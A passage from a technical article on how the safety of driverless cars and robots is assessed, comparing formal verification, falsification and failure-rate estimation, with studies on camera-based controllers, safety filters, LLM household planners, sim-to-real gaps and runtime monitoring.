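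Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, cautioned in Infobae's report that summary dashboards can serve as public relations and play down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. A crash rate does omit these, but that doesn't make it wrong. David Harkey, president of IIHS, said that the current reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

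### What a software update does to the miles

Waymo's 271 million miles combine the driving of many software releases, and Waymo decides whether each release is ready for the road. Strictly, the intervals in the table describe the average of all the versions that drove, weighted by distance, rather than any single policy. Strigini noted that the original calculation assumes the system doesn't change.

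A bad update can also be hard to notice in the overall crash rate of a large record. Suppose a new release doubles the rate of injury crashes, and vehicles running it drive 10 million miles. They would have about 13 such crashes instead of 7, but the rate for the whole record would rise only from 0.67 to 0.70 per million miles.

The strictest response is to restart the mileage count from zero after each update, and whether this is practical depends on the type of crash. Human drivers in these areas have about 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so a new release would need to drive 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that it is better. The fleet drove about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026, and at that pace 14 million miles would take less than four weeks. Showing that the release is also better on deaths would take 275 million miles, or more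 than 16 months, during which the software could not change.

To count the older miles as evidence for a new release, a company has to argue that the update didn't make the car more dangerous. The argument might rest on simulated comparisons of the two versions or on evidence that the update affects only certain situations. Confidence in the new release then depends on that argument as well as on the miles.

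## Cameras and large robot policies: what each approach can take in

Counting Waymo's crashes requires no knowledge of the software that drives its cars. A proof about the same cars would require the weights of every network, the equations of motion, and a mathematical description of what the sensors record at every point on the road. Nobody has such a description, so one dispute about the three approaches is whether they work at all on the robots people build, many of which steer by camera or follow instructions in plain language.

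### What each approach requires

| Approach | Knowledge of the robot | Knowledge of its surroundings | Specification | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | network weights | equations for the physics and the sensors | a formula | none |
| Falsification | ability to run it | a simulator | a formula, ideally with a safety margin | none, unless the goal is the most likely failure |
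| Estimation in simulation | ability to run it | a simulator | a pass-or-fail check | the operating distribution |
| Estimation from physical trials | the robot itself | none | a pass-or-fail check, possibly by a person | trials drawn from the operating distribution |

Falsification and estimation can also use gradients, which measure how a small change in each disturbance would change the safety margin. Gradients speed up a search, but neither approach requires them. Simulated annealing, for example, searches without gradients.

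### Why cameras are hard for proofs

At each control step, a reachability tool takes a set of states and bounds the commands the network could give. If the network's inputs are position and speed, the tool can feed in the set directly. If the input is a camera image, the tool first needs the set of images the camera could record from those states. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that no equation gives this set. The image depends on shadows, worn paint and rain on the lens as well as on where the robot is.

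A verification tool could check every possible image, but nearly all of them are noise, and the network might respond to noise with any command. It could instead start from recorded images and let each pixel vary slightly. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, object that this covers pixel noise but not skid marks on a runway or a change in lighting.

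### Replacing the camera with a learned image generator

Katz and colleagues trained a neural network to generate the camera images. Their controller uses a camera on the wing to steer a small aircraft along a runway at 5 metres per second. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading, and two random numbers that account for other variation, such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible. Connecting the generator to the control network gives a single network with four inputs, which existing tools can analyse.

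This early result needed drastic simplifications. The original colour images measured 200 by 360 pixels, or 216,000 numbers each. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024), the taxiing study reduced them to 8 by 16 pixels in grayscale and replaced its first generator with a smaller one. The smaller generator had four layers of 256 units. Katz and colleagues divided the possible states into 16,384 cells and proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it, provided that its heading error is reasonably small.

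The proof covers only the images that the generator can produce. To check how much this leaves out, Katz and colleagues measured the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator could produce. This showed that one version of the generator missed large parts of the centre-line dashes. The check could not reveal conditions missing from the training images, which came from a flight simulator and showed 200 metres of one runway. The researchers left other weather and times of day to future work.

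By September 2026, the CLIPPER researchers had applied the method to a car that must brake before it hits a stationary obstacle. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) analyses two versions of this benchmark, one with grayscale images and one with colour, both at 32 by 32 pixels. One network estimates the distance to the obstacle from the image, and another, with layers of 400 and 300 units, sets the braking 20 times a second. The researchers divided the starting conditions, which range up to 60 metres in distance and 30 metres per second in speed, into 10,000 cells.

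| Images | Method | Cells proved safe | Cells with a failure | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grayscale | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grayscale | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

More than half of the new grayscale proofs came from working backward from a collision to the states that could lead to it. In colour, all but three of the undecided cells were ones the researchers had not yet analysed. They estimate that finishing would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total, because the last fifth of the cells needs most of the computation.

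The failures are weak evidence against the network. At full braking the car slows by 7.93 metres per second every second, so it needs about 57 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. The tool found failures in 35% of the grid's cells, but by the same formula, the car starts too close and too fast for any controller to stop it in time in nearly a third of the grid.

The search for failures, mostly by plain random sampling, had already sorted the grayscale cells correctly, which is another argument for falsification. Every cell where it found no failure was later proved safe, and the proofs took most of the 1,043 GPU-hours. But nobody could have known before the proofs that the sorting was correct, and sampling works unusually well here because the state has only two variables.

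The complete proof also uses the less realistic of the two camera models. That model, an older generator of grayscale images, scored 0.449 for structural similarity to the simulator's frames, where 1 means identical. For the colour version, Akinwande and colleagues trained their own camera model, which scored 0.823 with only 29,000 parameters. Its extra inputs represent physical quantities such as lighting, so a proof that uses it covers a stated range of conditions. Both models imitate a simulator's camera, and Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee that either model matches it. They name training on real images as a next step.

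The network that reads the images is a further bottleneck. Akinwande and colleagues tried three versions on the colour benchmark, with about 10 GPU-hours for each:

| Image-reading network | Parameters | Average distance error | Cells proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 0.38 m | 120 |
| Attention, small | 112,000 | 0.38 m | 55 |
| Attention, original size | 1.73 million | 0.17 m | 10 |

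Large language models are built on attention, and finding tight bounds for it remains an open problem. For this reason, the main result on colour images uses a convolutional network. An engineer who wants a proof would have to accept a network whose distance errors are more than twice as large as those of a network that uses attention.

Researchers disagree about whether the camera model should include random variation. Geng and colleagues argue that with random inputs that have no physical meaning, the tool must cover far more images than the camera would produce. Their model generates exactly one image for each state, and its training gives extra weight to the pixels that affect the controller's actions. On four benchmarks, the computed bounds on the safety margin were 1.9 to 69 times narrower with this model than with an older kind of generator. On a camera-controlled cart-pole, splitting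 cells according to how the controller's actions change cut the undecided share from 21.88% to 8.18%.

Akinwande and colleagues reply that a model with one image per state leaves out the variation that makes cameras difficult. They seem to be right for outdoor robots, because a proof that assumes one image per state does not cover the same road at dusk. The simpler model may be enough for a robot under constant factory lighting.

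### Assuming a bound on perception error

Another way to deal with cameras is to leave the images out of the proof. A perception contract is a bound on how far the robot's estimate may be from the truth, which can depend on the robot's true state. It has to meet two conditions:

- Conformance: the real perception system stays within the bound.
- Correctness: the robot is safe whenever its estimates stay within the bound.

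The assumed error limit of 0.25 metres is a perception contract for the robot that stops in front of a wall. Widening the limit makes conformance easier, but correctness fails if the limit exceeds 0.3 metres.

In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to a simulated aircraft that lands by camera. Its perception system finds landmarks on the runway with a neural network and calculates the aircraft's position from them. They considered this system far beyond the reach of network verification tools, so they only ran it and recorded its errors. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

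1. Sample states and lighting conditions, and fit a bound that contains a chosen share of the estimates.
2. Compute the reachable set for an aircraft whose estimates can be anywhere within the bound.
3. If the set stays inside the approach corridor, stop and report the contract. If it lies entirely outside at some moment, report a counterexample.
4. Otherwise, split the starting states, remove the lighting conditions where perception is worst, and repeat.

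If a share q of n random samples conforms, then with confidence 1 − δ the true share is at least

q − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

To keep the subtracted term at 1% with 99.9% confidence, n must be about 34,500. Li and colleagues used 40,000 samples, of which 92.4% conformed. The algorithm removed much of the very dim and very bright lighting, as well as a region of ordinary brightness where glare from the sun hid the runway markings. All 30 simulated landings in the remaining conditions were safe, while eight of ten landings in the removed conditions failed.

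The proof, however, assumes that every estimate during a landing stays within the bound. The 30 safe landings contained about 30,000 estimates, and 410 of them, about 14 per landing, fell outside it. So the proof did not apply to at least some of these landings, and one landing left the computed reachable set. The landings probably stayed safe because a few bad estimates among a thousand barely change an aircraft's path. Thirty safe landings alone show only that the failure rate is below about 10%.

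For a racing drone with 12 state variables, the same researchers had to accept a contract that only 72.4% of the samples met. All 20 simulated flights within the approved fog and lighting conditions were safe, and 19 of the 20 flights outside those conditions failed.

Contracts can handle a perception system of any size because they treat it as a black box. But the evaluator then has to estimate from samples whether the system conforms to its contract, and as with other estimates, the result depends on how the evaluator draws the samples. Li and colleagues say their guarantee makes sense only if conditions in use follow the same distribution as the samples.

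### Why large policies defeat current proofs

Some recent robots run on a vision-language-action model, such as the general-purpose policy π₀ from the previous section. This kind of network takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" and outputs the robot's movements. Besides processing images, these models use attention layers and are very large. No controller in the ARCH competition had more than a thousand neurons, and the largest image-processing network in the braking study had 1.73 million parameters. Mistral-7B, one of the smaller language models that researchers have tested as a household robot's planner, has about 7 billion, roughly 4,000 times as many as the braking network.

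Even with a fast enough tool, somebody would have to write the specification. In the research agenda *Making Embodied AI Reliable*, Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026) argue that a goal like "do not harm humans" is often too ambiguous to formalise. At the other extreme, a rule about individual pixels would have no clear meaning. A limit on contact force would cover a collision but not a hot drink spilled on somebody's lap.

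This is also a problem for falsification and estimation, since both depend on deciding which runs count as failures. It is easier to handle there because a person can watch a recording and judge whether the robot did harm, whereas a proof requires a definition of failure in advance.

Zheng and colleagues call proofs about a whole system of this kind computationally intractable. They suggest proving properties of the parts separately and linking perception to planning with a symbolic description of the scene (which objects are present and how they relate). A proof about the planner would then assume that the description is accurate, much as a perception contract assumes a bound on the error.

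### Putting a small filter around a large policy

A safety filter may make it unnecessary to prove anything about the policy. The filter is a small program that checks each command before the motors receive it and replaces any command that could lead to a violation. In *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in robots with AI, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that filters on a model's text do not check whether an action respects physical limits. An instruction with no harmful words can still produce a dangerous movement. They recommend additional checks while the robot is running, and list control barrier functions among the ways to keep its actions within bounds.

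Suppose a large policy drives the robot in front of the wall. The robot's speed never exceeds 2 m/s, and it can speed up or brake at 2 m/s². Every tenth of a second, the filter computes B, the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. Even if the robot accelerates toward the wall, B falls by less than 0.4 metres before the next check. The filter therefore passes the policy's command on if B is at least 0.4 metres and otherwise applies the brakes. This keeps B above zero, so the robot never hits the wall. The proof takes a few lines and doesn't depend on the policy, so it holds for a policy of any size.

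But the filter needs the distance to the wall. If a neural network estimates that distance from camera images, bounding the perception error is again a problem. A laser rangefinder is easier to describe mathematically, although its beam may pass through a glass door. The survey *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns that harm can still occur when the sensing behind a safeguard degrades.

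Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) tested a related safeguard in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*. It uses perception contracts in reverse. A learned model takes each camera estimate and works out the range of states the car might be in, and the controller acts on the most dangerous of them. In simulated cruise control, they varied the weather and the road and collected 45 scenarios in which the original system was unsafe. The safeguard prevented the violation in 33 of them and made trips 2.8% longer on average. Miao and colleagues attribute the other 12 failures to the learned range, which did not always contain the true state.

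A filter also needs a safe command to fall back on. Braking works for a robot on wheels, but *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that an immediate stop can be dangerous for one that is balancing or carrying a load. A filter can only enforce rules about things it can detect. To keep metal out of a microwave, it would have to recognise metal, which probably requires another large network.

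### Checking instructions, plans and movements

SENTINEL, the framework by Zhan and colleagues, deals with rules of this kind. It evaluates simulated household robots in which a large AI model chooses the actions, and it checks them at three stages:

- Instructions: the model translates a safety rule from English into temporal logic, and a program tests whether the result is logically equivalent to the correct formula.
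- Plans: a program checks the model's planned steps against the rules before the robot moves.
- Movements: the robot carries out the task several times in a simulator, and a program checks everything that happened.

For example, the microwave rule becomes "at no time is the microwave on with metal inside". The table shows results for the five language models that Zhan and colleagues tested at all three stages.

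| Model | Rules translated correctly | Safe plans | Safe runs | Runs both safe and successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 89.9% | 67.3% | 51.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.4% | 91.9% | 55.0% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 84.5% | 96.5% | 34.9% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0% | 86.5% | 30.7% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.1% | 91.2% | 26.9% | 11.1% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 translated the most rules correctly but were not the safest in action. They broke at least one rule in about two thirds or more of their runs. Plans and runs used different simulators, so the columns aren't strictly comparable, but Zhan and colleagues give a plausible reason for the drop between plans and runs. A model can choose a sensible step, such as putting down a phone, but give coordinates next to water, and the software that moves the arm has no safeguard against this.

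In its final stage, SENTINEL merges the sampled runs into a tree and checks rules such as "on all paths, the microwave is never on with metal inside". "All paths" means all paths in the tree, which contains only what the robot did in the sampled runs, so passing the check does not verify the robot's other possible behavior. Zhan and colleagues sampled five runs per task. If all five runs of a task are safe, its failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

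Checking observed runs against exact rules is still much better than using another AI model to judge them. When Zhan and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 as a judge, it recognised 95% of the safe runs, but for nearly 83% of the unsafe runs it either missed the violation or misidentified it. Feedback from SENTINEL, which includes the violating run, improved the robot's safety rate by 10.8%, while the judge's feedback improved it by 5.2%.

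In a small hardware check, a Franka robot arm had to heat vegetables in a microwave that already contained an aluminium can. One plan removed the can first, and the other went straight to heating. SENTINEL rejected the second plan in simulation, and the plan led to the same violation on the real arm. Zhan and colleagues don't count this as evidence that simulated results carry over to real robots, because the check concerned the order of the steps and not the physics. They also leave to future work policies that output continuous movements, such as vision-language-action models.

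For those policies, evaluators can vary the objects, lighting and instructions and observe the results without needing equations. Predicting real failures without running every trial on hardware is harder, and the simulator in the π₀ trials did so only partly. Learned camera models may help too. Akinwande and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ward and others as evidence that failures found in such models also occur on real systems.

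### What would settle the dispute

Proofs about camera-based controllers would be much more convincing if one held up in physical tests run by people who had no part in the proof. The braking car is a good candidate for such a test. Its developers would train the camera model on real images, then publish the cells they had proved safe and the range of lighting and weather the proof covers. A separate team would drive a real car toward a soft obstacle, with starting distances and speeds drawn at random from those cells.

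Three hundred runs without a collision would put the failure rate below about 1%, at 95% confidence. A single collision within the stated conditions would show that the camera model or the equations of motion had left something out. Engineers could use the recorded images to help determine which, by checking whether the camera model could produce similar ones.

Passing this test would not show that the proof was worth the computation, because random sampling might have identified the same safe cells. To show that, the proof would have to succeed on a system with more state variables, and the attempt to prove safety would have to reveal a failure that a search using the same amount of computation had missed.

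A safety filter's guarantee should hold for any policy, so testers could use a harsher test that replaces the policy with an algorithm that searches for actions that would make the robot crash. If the filter still prevented crashes on a real robot, the size of the policy would no longer affect whether the robot follows the rules that the filter enforces.

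## How far results about a model hold for the real robot

The proof for the braking car covers only equations and a learned camera model, so the car itself still needs a physical test. Falsification and estimation in simulation have the same limitation, but an error in the model does not affect all three approaches equally, as in the example of the robot that stops in front of a wall.

If the real brakes are 5% weaker than the model assumes, the robot slows at 1.9 m/s² instead of 2 m/s², and its stopping distance grows from 1 metre to about 1.053 metres.

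- The proof allowed distance errors of up to 0.25 metres, which left 0.05 metres to spare. The longer stopping distance uses that up, so the conclusion is false for the real robot.
- The counterexample, with an error of 0.4 metres, still ends in a collision. It would be a false alarm only if the real brakes were at least 11% stronger than the modelled ones.
- The failure probability rises from 0.00135 to about 0.0067, roughly five times as much.

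For a proof to carry over to the real robot, the equations of motion and the disturbance bounds must be correct throughout the allowed set. A counterexample requires the simulator to be accurate only for one run. An estimated failure probability requires the simulator to be accurate across all the conditions the robot will meet, and the operating distribution P₀ must also be correct. Counterexamples are therefore the least sensitive of the three to modelling errors, but they are also the weakest results, since each shows only a single failure.

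### A proven controller that failed outside its proven set

Sinha and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a controller that another group had already verified. The task is MountainCar, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning. An underpowered car has to climb a hill, and it must first back up the opposite slope to gather speed. With position y and velocity v, each step computes

- next y = y + v
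- next v = v + 0.0015u − 0.0025 cos(3y),

where u is the network's command, between −1 and 1. The car earns a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and loses 0.1u² at every step.

Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, trained a network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons for this task. They proved that the car earns a reward of at least 90 from every starting position between −0.59 and −0.4 if it starts at rest. Their tool, also called Verisig, rewrites the network as a set of differential equations, so that an existing reachability tool can analyse the network and the car together. They had to divide the starting positions into 12 intervals, and verifying them all took about three hours. From ten of the intervals, the car always reached the goal within 100 steps, which guarantees at least 90 because 100 steps at full power reduce the reward by only 10. The proof failed between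 −0.6 and −0.59, and a simulated run from −0.6 earned only 88.

Sinha and colleagues kept the verified positions but drew the initial velocity from N(0, 10⁻⁴), a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 10⁻⁴. The standard deviation is 0.01, a seventh of the car's top speed. They ran 50 million simulations, and the car earned 90 or less with a frequency of 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, or about 800 times. (Some of these cars may still have reached the goal by using more power than the specification allows.)

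The proof is correct, but it covers only cars that start at rest. The 50 million runs drew their starting velocities from a continuous distribution, in which a velocity of exactly zero has probability zero, so essentially none of them started inside the verified set. Here, as in the aircraft benchmark with its model of the pilot's response, the verdict was correct for the behaviour that the evaluators had allowed.

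A verifier could widen the set to include other velocities, but this would add a dimension. If each of the 12 position intervals also needed 12 velocity ranges, there would be 144 boxes. The calculation would then take about 36 hours, assuming each box took as long as before. In their other example, a simulated quadrotor, Ivanov and colleagues needed 16 boxes and seven and a half hours to verify a two-dimensional set of starting positions only 10 centimetres across. Newer tools are faster, so computing time may not be the main obstacle for a car this simple.

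The larger difficulty is that the wider claim is false, as the 800 failing runs show, so no tool could prove it. Whoever is verifying the car would have to exclude the irregular failing region from the claim or retrain the network. Still, an attempt to prove the wider claim could have revealed the weakness without anyone guessing a distribution for the velocity. The model also limits the car's speed to 0.07, so a verifier could in principle cover every possible velocity, but wind and other road users rarely have such a convenient limit.

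The estimate of 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ has a similar weakness. It applies to velocities with a standard deviation of 0.01, and an engineer can't tell from it what happens if the real standard deviation is 0.02.

### When the operating distribution is slightly wrong

A simple calculation shows how much an error in P₀ can matter. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. Suppose the true distribution is within a distance ε of P₀. Failure is an event, so its true probability is at most

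p + ε.

The true probability can be this high. In the worst case, the true distribution assigns ε more probability to failing disturbances than the model does, and ε less to safe ones.

If p is 10⁻⁵ and ε is 10⁻³, the bound is 0.00101. An evaluator who has measured a failure rate of one in 100,000 in simulation can then claim only that the real robot fails in at most about one in 1,000 runs. More simulation would not help, because even a perfect estimate of p leaves ε unchanged. A model with an ε of 10⁻³ is also very good, since it gets the probability of every event right to within a tenth of a percentage point.

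To support a claim near 10⁻⁵, ε would have to be about that small too. By the rule of three, ruling out an omitted situation that occurs once in 100,000 runs, at 95% confidence, takes 300,000 independent observations of the real environment. Bounding p directly would take the same number of failure-free trials. Observations are usually cheaper than trials, since a roadside camera can record traffic without the robot, but needing so many removes much of the apparent saving from simulation.

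Simulator errors add up in the same way. If, in a share δ of all runs, the simulator shows a safe outcome where the real robot would fail, the real failure probability can be as high as p + δ.

The bound p + ε is pessimistic, because it assumes that every error in P₀ hides a failure. Distributionally robust estimation can give a tighter bound. The evaluator chooses a set of distributions around P₀ and computes the highest failure probability that any of them gives. The answer depends heavily on the set:

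- If no disturbance is more than K times as likely as P₀ says, the failure probability is at most Kp. With K = 3, a p of 10⁻⁵ becomes 3 × 10⁻⁵. This assumes that P₀ leaves out nothing that can happen.
- If the true disturbances are those of P₀, each shifted by a limited amount, new situations are possible, but they must resemble the modelled ones. For the stopping robot, shifting the error by up to 2 centimetres raises p from 0.00135 to about 0.0026.
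- A total variation limit allows entirely new situations, but it gives the weak bound above.

Somebody has to justify the choice of P₀ with something other than simulated data. Sinha and colleagues warn that a gap between P₀ and reality could cause overconfidence. They suggest complementing their method with robust estimation, and want regulators and companies to standardise the operating conditions for particular tasks.

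A related method assumes a limit on the sim-to-real gap, the difference between how a robot behaves in a simulator and in the world. Chen and Weng review a version by Vincent and others that uses simulated runs to bound the real robot's performance. They note that the bound is valid only if the assumed limit is correct, and that a more cautious assumption loosens it. Evaluators can instead measure the simulator's average error by pairing real trials with simulated ones, as SureSim does.

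### Replaying simulated runs on real robots

The most direct evidence about a simulator comes from repeating its runs on hardware. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, did this with a Lincoln sedan running Baidu's open-source driving system, Apollo. They built a detailed virtual copy of a test track in California. In the scenario, the car turns right while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. A test counts as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian come within 2.5 metres of each other.

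The researchers simulated 1,294 tests, varying when the pedestrian starts, how far they walk and how long they hesitate, and 2% of the tests were unsafe. They chose seven to repeat on the track with a pedestrian dummy: two that were unsafe, three that were safe but close to unsafe tests, and two that were safe and had only safe neighbours. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment, and about 25 runs took another half day.

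The two tests that failed in simulation led to unsafe behaviour in five of eight track runs, including one collision with the dummy. The five tests that were safe in simulation were also safe in 14 of 15 track runs. In the other run, the real car came within 1.94 metres, whereas the simulated car had kept 5.85 metres away.

Two runs of the same test were unsafe for different reasons. In one, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian dummy for at least a second and hit it. In the other, its planning was at fault. Across all six unsafe runs, the most common problem was that Apollo alternated between yielding to the pedestrian and trying to pass first. Engineers can therefore use a simulated failure to find a dangerous situation, even if the simulation doesn't reproduce everything that goes wrong there.

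Fremont and colleagues then fed the timings recorded on the track back into the simulator. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not properly model a slight uphill slope. The worst mismatch between the real and simulated paths, in position or timing, was about 5 to 11 metres or seconds. A safety guarantee could carry over from the simulator to the car if this mismatch were small enough compared with the safety margin in simulation. But none of the seven tests had a simulated margin above 3.5 metres, and the researchers concluded that their simulator was not accurate enough to transfer a guarantee.

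In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026) found the opposite pattern with a LeoRover, a small wheeled robot that steers by camera. Their search adds patches of noise to the camera image, concentrating on the parts that most affect the network's steering. They checked 120 of the simulator's predictions on the physical robot.

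| Study | Simulated failures that also failed on hardware | Simulated safe runs that stayed safe on hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Fremont and colleagues | 5 of 8 (62.5%) | 14 of 15 (93.3%) |
| Sohail and colleagues | 58 of 61 (95%) | 31 of 59 (53%) |

The choice of tests probably explains much of the difference. Sohail and colleagues designed their noise to make the robot fail, and it did so in 72% of the hardware checks, compared with 26% of the runs on the track. When most tests are close to failure, a small effect missing from the simulator is enough to turn a run predicted to be safe into a failure. Fremont and colleagues chose to include tests far from any failure. Their sample is also small, since the eight runs of simulated failures came from only two tests.

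The rover's simulator predicted only 67% of the failures that occurred on hardware. A failure probability estimated with such a simulator could be too low, but dividing the estimate by 0.67 would not correct it, because the tests were not random draws from P₀.

Proofs have also been tested on hardware. *Case Study* (2019) used Verisig on a small racing car that drives along a corridor and around a corner. A network steers the car using 21 distance readings from a laser scanner (lidar). The specification requires the car to stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds. Verisig verified seven of the twelve controllers with this setup. On the other five, the program ran out of time or crashed. Each of the twelve controllers then drove the car ten times in a real corridor with most of the reflective surfaces covered, and ten times with them uncovered. The table shows how many runs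 ended without the car hitting a wall.

| Controllers | Reflective surfaces covered | Uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Seven verified | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| Five not verified | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

Every crash by a verified controller shows that some part of the model was wrong. The main error was in the sensor model, which did not account for laser beams bouncing off shiny surfaces. When this happens, the lidar detects no obstacle in that direction. With the shiny surfaces uncovered, one verified controller completed none of its ten runs and another completed two of its ten.

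*Case Study* describes verification as strongly correlated with safe driving when there are no reflections. Its counts don't support this well, since verified and unverified controllers drove safely about equally often with the reflective surfaces covered, at 91% and 90%. How easily a controller passed verification may be more informative. Five of the verified controllers passed with the starting positions divided into 0.5-centimetre pieces, and they drove safely in 45 of 50 runs with the surfaces uncovered. The two that needed 0.2-centimetre pieces drove safely in 2 of 20. But the two groups were also trained with different algorithms, which could explain the difference.

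Tests on data recorded from a real robot can also give misleading results. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of AI agents that write and test robot programs, describes a controller for robotic endoscopy that seemed to work when researchers replayed recorded data. On the physical system, all 16 insertion attempts ended in an emergency stop. The review adds that researchers rarely measure whether programs that pass in simulation also work on the robot.

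### Video models as simulators

In a conventional simulator, somebody has to model every object and surface. A world model avoids this by learning from recordings. It is a neural network that predicts the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's actions. The policy can act on the predicted images, so it can run in closed loop without a physical robot.

*Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) tested policies this way and used another AI model to judge from the generated video whether the robot had succeeded. The world model ranked the policies in the right order. It reproduced the robot arm's movements well, but it reproduced objects the arm touched less well.

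Later papers report that their models agree closely with real success rates. *PlayWorld* (2026), whose model learns from a robot's unsupervised play, reports a correlation of 0.88. *ProWorld* (2026), whose model predicts the robot's joint positions as well as the images, reports 0.95 across three policies and four tasks. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports the highest figure, 0.983, from a comparison of six policies on 90 sessions each. However, its model received the actions that each policy had taken in the real session, so the policy never reacted to the generated images. The comparison therefore tests how well the model predicts the consequences of known actions, but doesn't test whether the closed loop behaves correctly.

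A high correlation helps in choosing between policies, but it does not make the predicted rates accurate. A model that overstated every policy's success rate by 20 percentage points would have a perfect correlation. *PiL-World* (2026) therefore also measures the absolute difference between the predicted and real success rates, and how far into a run the first obvious error appears.

These studies also measure ordinary success rates rather than rare safety failures. *PlayWorld* used 20 real runs per policy, so the standard error of a success rate near 50% is about 11 percentage points. Even the 90 sessions per policy in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* are too few to distinguish a 1% failure rate from a one-in-a-million rate.

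The known errors are worrying for safety evaluation because many concern contact. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, lists objects that pass through each other, jump to another place or disappear. *PlayWorld* notes that a small error in the timing or force of a contact can change the outcome of a run. According to *ProWorld*, a world model also overestimates a policy unless the model preserves the outcomes of failed actions, such as the cup staying on the table after a missed grasp. The automatic judge may also miss failures. *RoboWorld* (2026) found its AI judge more lenient than people, and a judge sometimes reported success in videos where the scene had hardly changed.

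Even if a world model reproduces a policy's success rate, it may generate the wrong kinds of failure. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tests whether a world model reproduces the visible errors that the policy makes in the reference environment, and whether it predicts the drop in success between two similar conditions.

A counterexample found by falsification depends on the simulator being accurate at only one point, but the search may choose a point where the simulator is wrong. According to the survey, a policy or search that optimises against a world model can exploit the model's errors. When a search finds a failure in a world model, engineers should therefore check that it also occurs on the robot or in an independent simulator before they redesign anything.

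### Checking assumptions while the robot works

Some assumptions are easy to check while the robot is running. In MountainCar, the car could wait until its measured velocity is zero before starting. The verifier would then need to widen the set of starting velocities only enough to cover the measurement error. The racing car could count the laser beams that detect nothing where the corridor should have a wall, and slow down when there are several at once.

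Sinha and colleagues recommend anomaly detection for deployed robots as a complement to estimation, because it can reveal that conditions no longer match P₀. After an alarm, the robot or its operator should no longer rely on the original result, but this prevents harm only if there is still time to respond safely. For example, the stopping robot may detect that the floor is slippery only when it brakes for the wall, which is too late. Briefly testing the brakes further from the wall would reveal the problem in time.

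Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If a monitor checks ten readings a second and wrongly rejects one in 10,000, it interrupts the robot about every 17 minutes. With a looser threshold, the monitor interrupts the robot less often but misses more real violations.

Monitoring can also catch a gradual change that no single reading would reveal. Suppose the stopping robot's camera shifts, so that its distance estimates become 5 centimetres too long on average. The probability of a collision in each run is then 0.0062, so the first collision would take about 160 runs on average. But the robot can measure how far from the wall it stops, which gives the error in each run. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, 44 stops are enough to detect the shift 95% of the time. The chance of a collision during those 44 runs is about 24%, so the monitor would usually detect the shift before a collision.

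Monitoring works less well for rare situations that P₀ leaves out. If one run in 1,000 involves something new, such as a glass wall, the first case appears after 1,000 runs on average. The monitor has to detect that case immediately, with no earlier examples for comparison.

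## Whether failures exist or how often they occur: which answer supports approval

Monitoring begins only after somebody has approved the robot for use, so that decision has to rest on earlier evidence. Sinha and colleagues prefer to estimate a failure rate, because showing that some failure exists is trivial in a city. Lee and colleagues developed adaptive stress testing for a similar reason, but it looks for the most likely failure instead of estimating a rate.

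### Where the argument holds

The argument for failure rates holds if nobody can rule out harm and the evaluator knows the operating distribution P₀. City driving meets the first condition because every car can crash. Showing that a crash is possible therefore does not distinguish a good car from a bad one, whereas failure rates did distinguish the two racing agents with almost the same average reward.

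Factories often don't meet this condition. Suppose a robot arm is bolted to the floor, can reach 1.2 metres, and stands 2 metres from the nearest walkway. It can't hit anyone on the walkway, whatever its network commands. A thousand runs without contact would only show, with 95% confidence, that the probability of contact per run is below 0.3%, so the proof that contact is impossible is more informative here than the measurement. Sinha and colleagues themselves wrote in 2020 that the safety-critical autonomous systems then in use were limited to structured environments, where simpler controllers allow guarantees. Driverless taxis have since made that description out of date, but it still fits many industrial robots.

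The second condition is harder to meet because P₀ is usually an approximation, and some people who interact with robots don't behave according to a distribution.

### Deliberate interference

For the stopping robot, errors above 0.4 metres occur about once in 32,000 runs. If somebody hangs up a picture that makes the camera overestimate the distance by more than 0.4 metres, the robot hits the wall every time. An evaluator could try to include the probability of such a prank in P₀, but its past frequency is a poor guide to its future frequency once a video has spread and others can copy it.

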